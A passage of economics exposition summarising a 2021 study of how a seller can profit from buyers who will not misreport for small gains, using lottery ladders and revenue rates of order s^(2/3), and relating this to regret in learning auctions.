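So far, designers have accepted a gain from lying as a defect in exchange for lower regret or simpler rules. Balseiro, Besbes and Castro (2021), in *Mechanism Design under Approximate Incentive Compatibility*, ask how much a seller could earn by deliberately exploiting a buyer's unwillingness to lie for a small gain. They consider one sale to one buyer, whose value comes from a known distribution and who won't lie for a gain of s or less.

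If s is zero, the seller can do no better than post a fixed price. If s is small, the possible extra revenue depends on how sharply revenue falls when the posted price is slightly wrong. In the usual smooth case, it is of order s^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor in the upper bound. For s = 0.001, s^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times the gain the buyer passes up. If the buyer's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the best posted price of 0.5 earns 0.25, so ignoring constants, the increase would be about 4%.

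The seller gets this extra revenue by offering a ladder of lotteries instead of a single price. Each rung gives a slightly higher chance of getting the item for a higher payment. The seller can overcharge by about s at each rung without making it worthwhile for the buyer to claim a lower value, and these overcharges add up. A rough calculation gives the exponent. A ladder that covers a range of values of width w can have about √(w/s) rungs before the buyer gains by skipping several at once, so the overcharges total about √(w × s). But spreading sales over a range of prices instead of using the best one loses revenue of order w². The gain and the loss balance when w is about s^(1/3), and both are then of order s^(2/3).

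Without lotteries, the extra revenue is only of order s. In the best case, where revenue hardly changes with the price, lotteries can raise it to nearly s^(1/2) but no further.

These rates suggest that the slack in an asymptotic guarantee can be worth more to the seller than the regret. An auction that allows a total gain from lying of order T^(2/3) has slack of about 0.01 per round over a million rounds. If a seller could use that slack in every round as in a single sale, its extra revenue would be of order 0.01^(2/3), or about 0.046 per round. The total would be 46,000, compared with regret of order 10,000, again ignoring constants. But the seller would have to know the distribution of values, which the learning auctions don't require. Buyers would also have to pass up gains from lying, and Balseiro and colleagues assume that a buyer with several good enough reports picks the one that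 is best for the seller.
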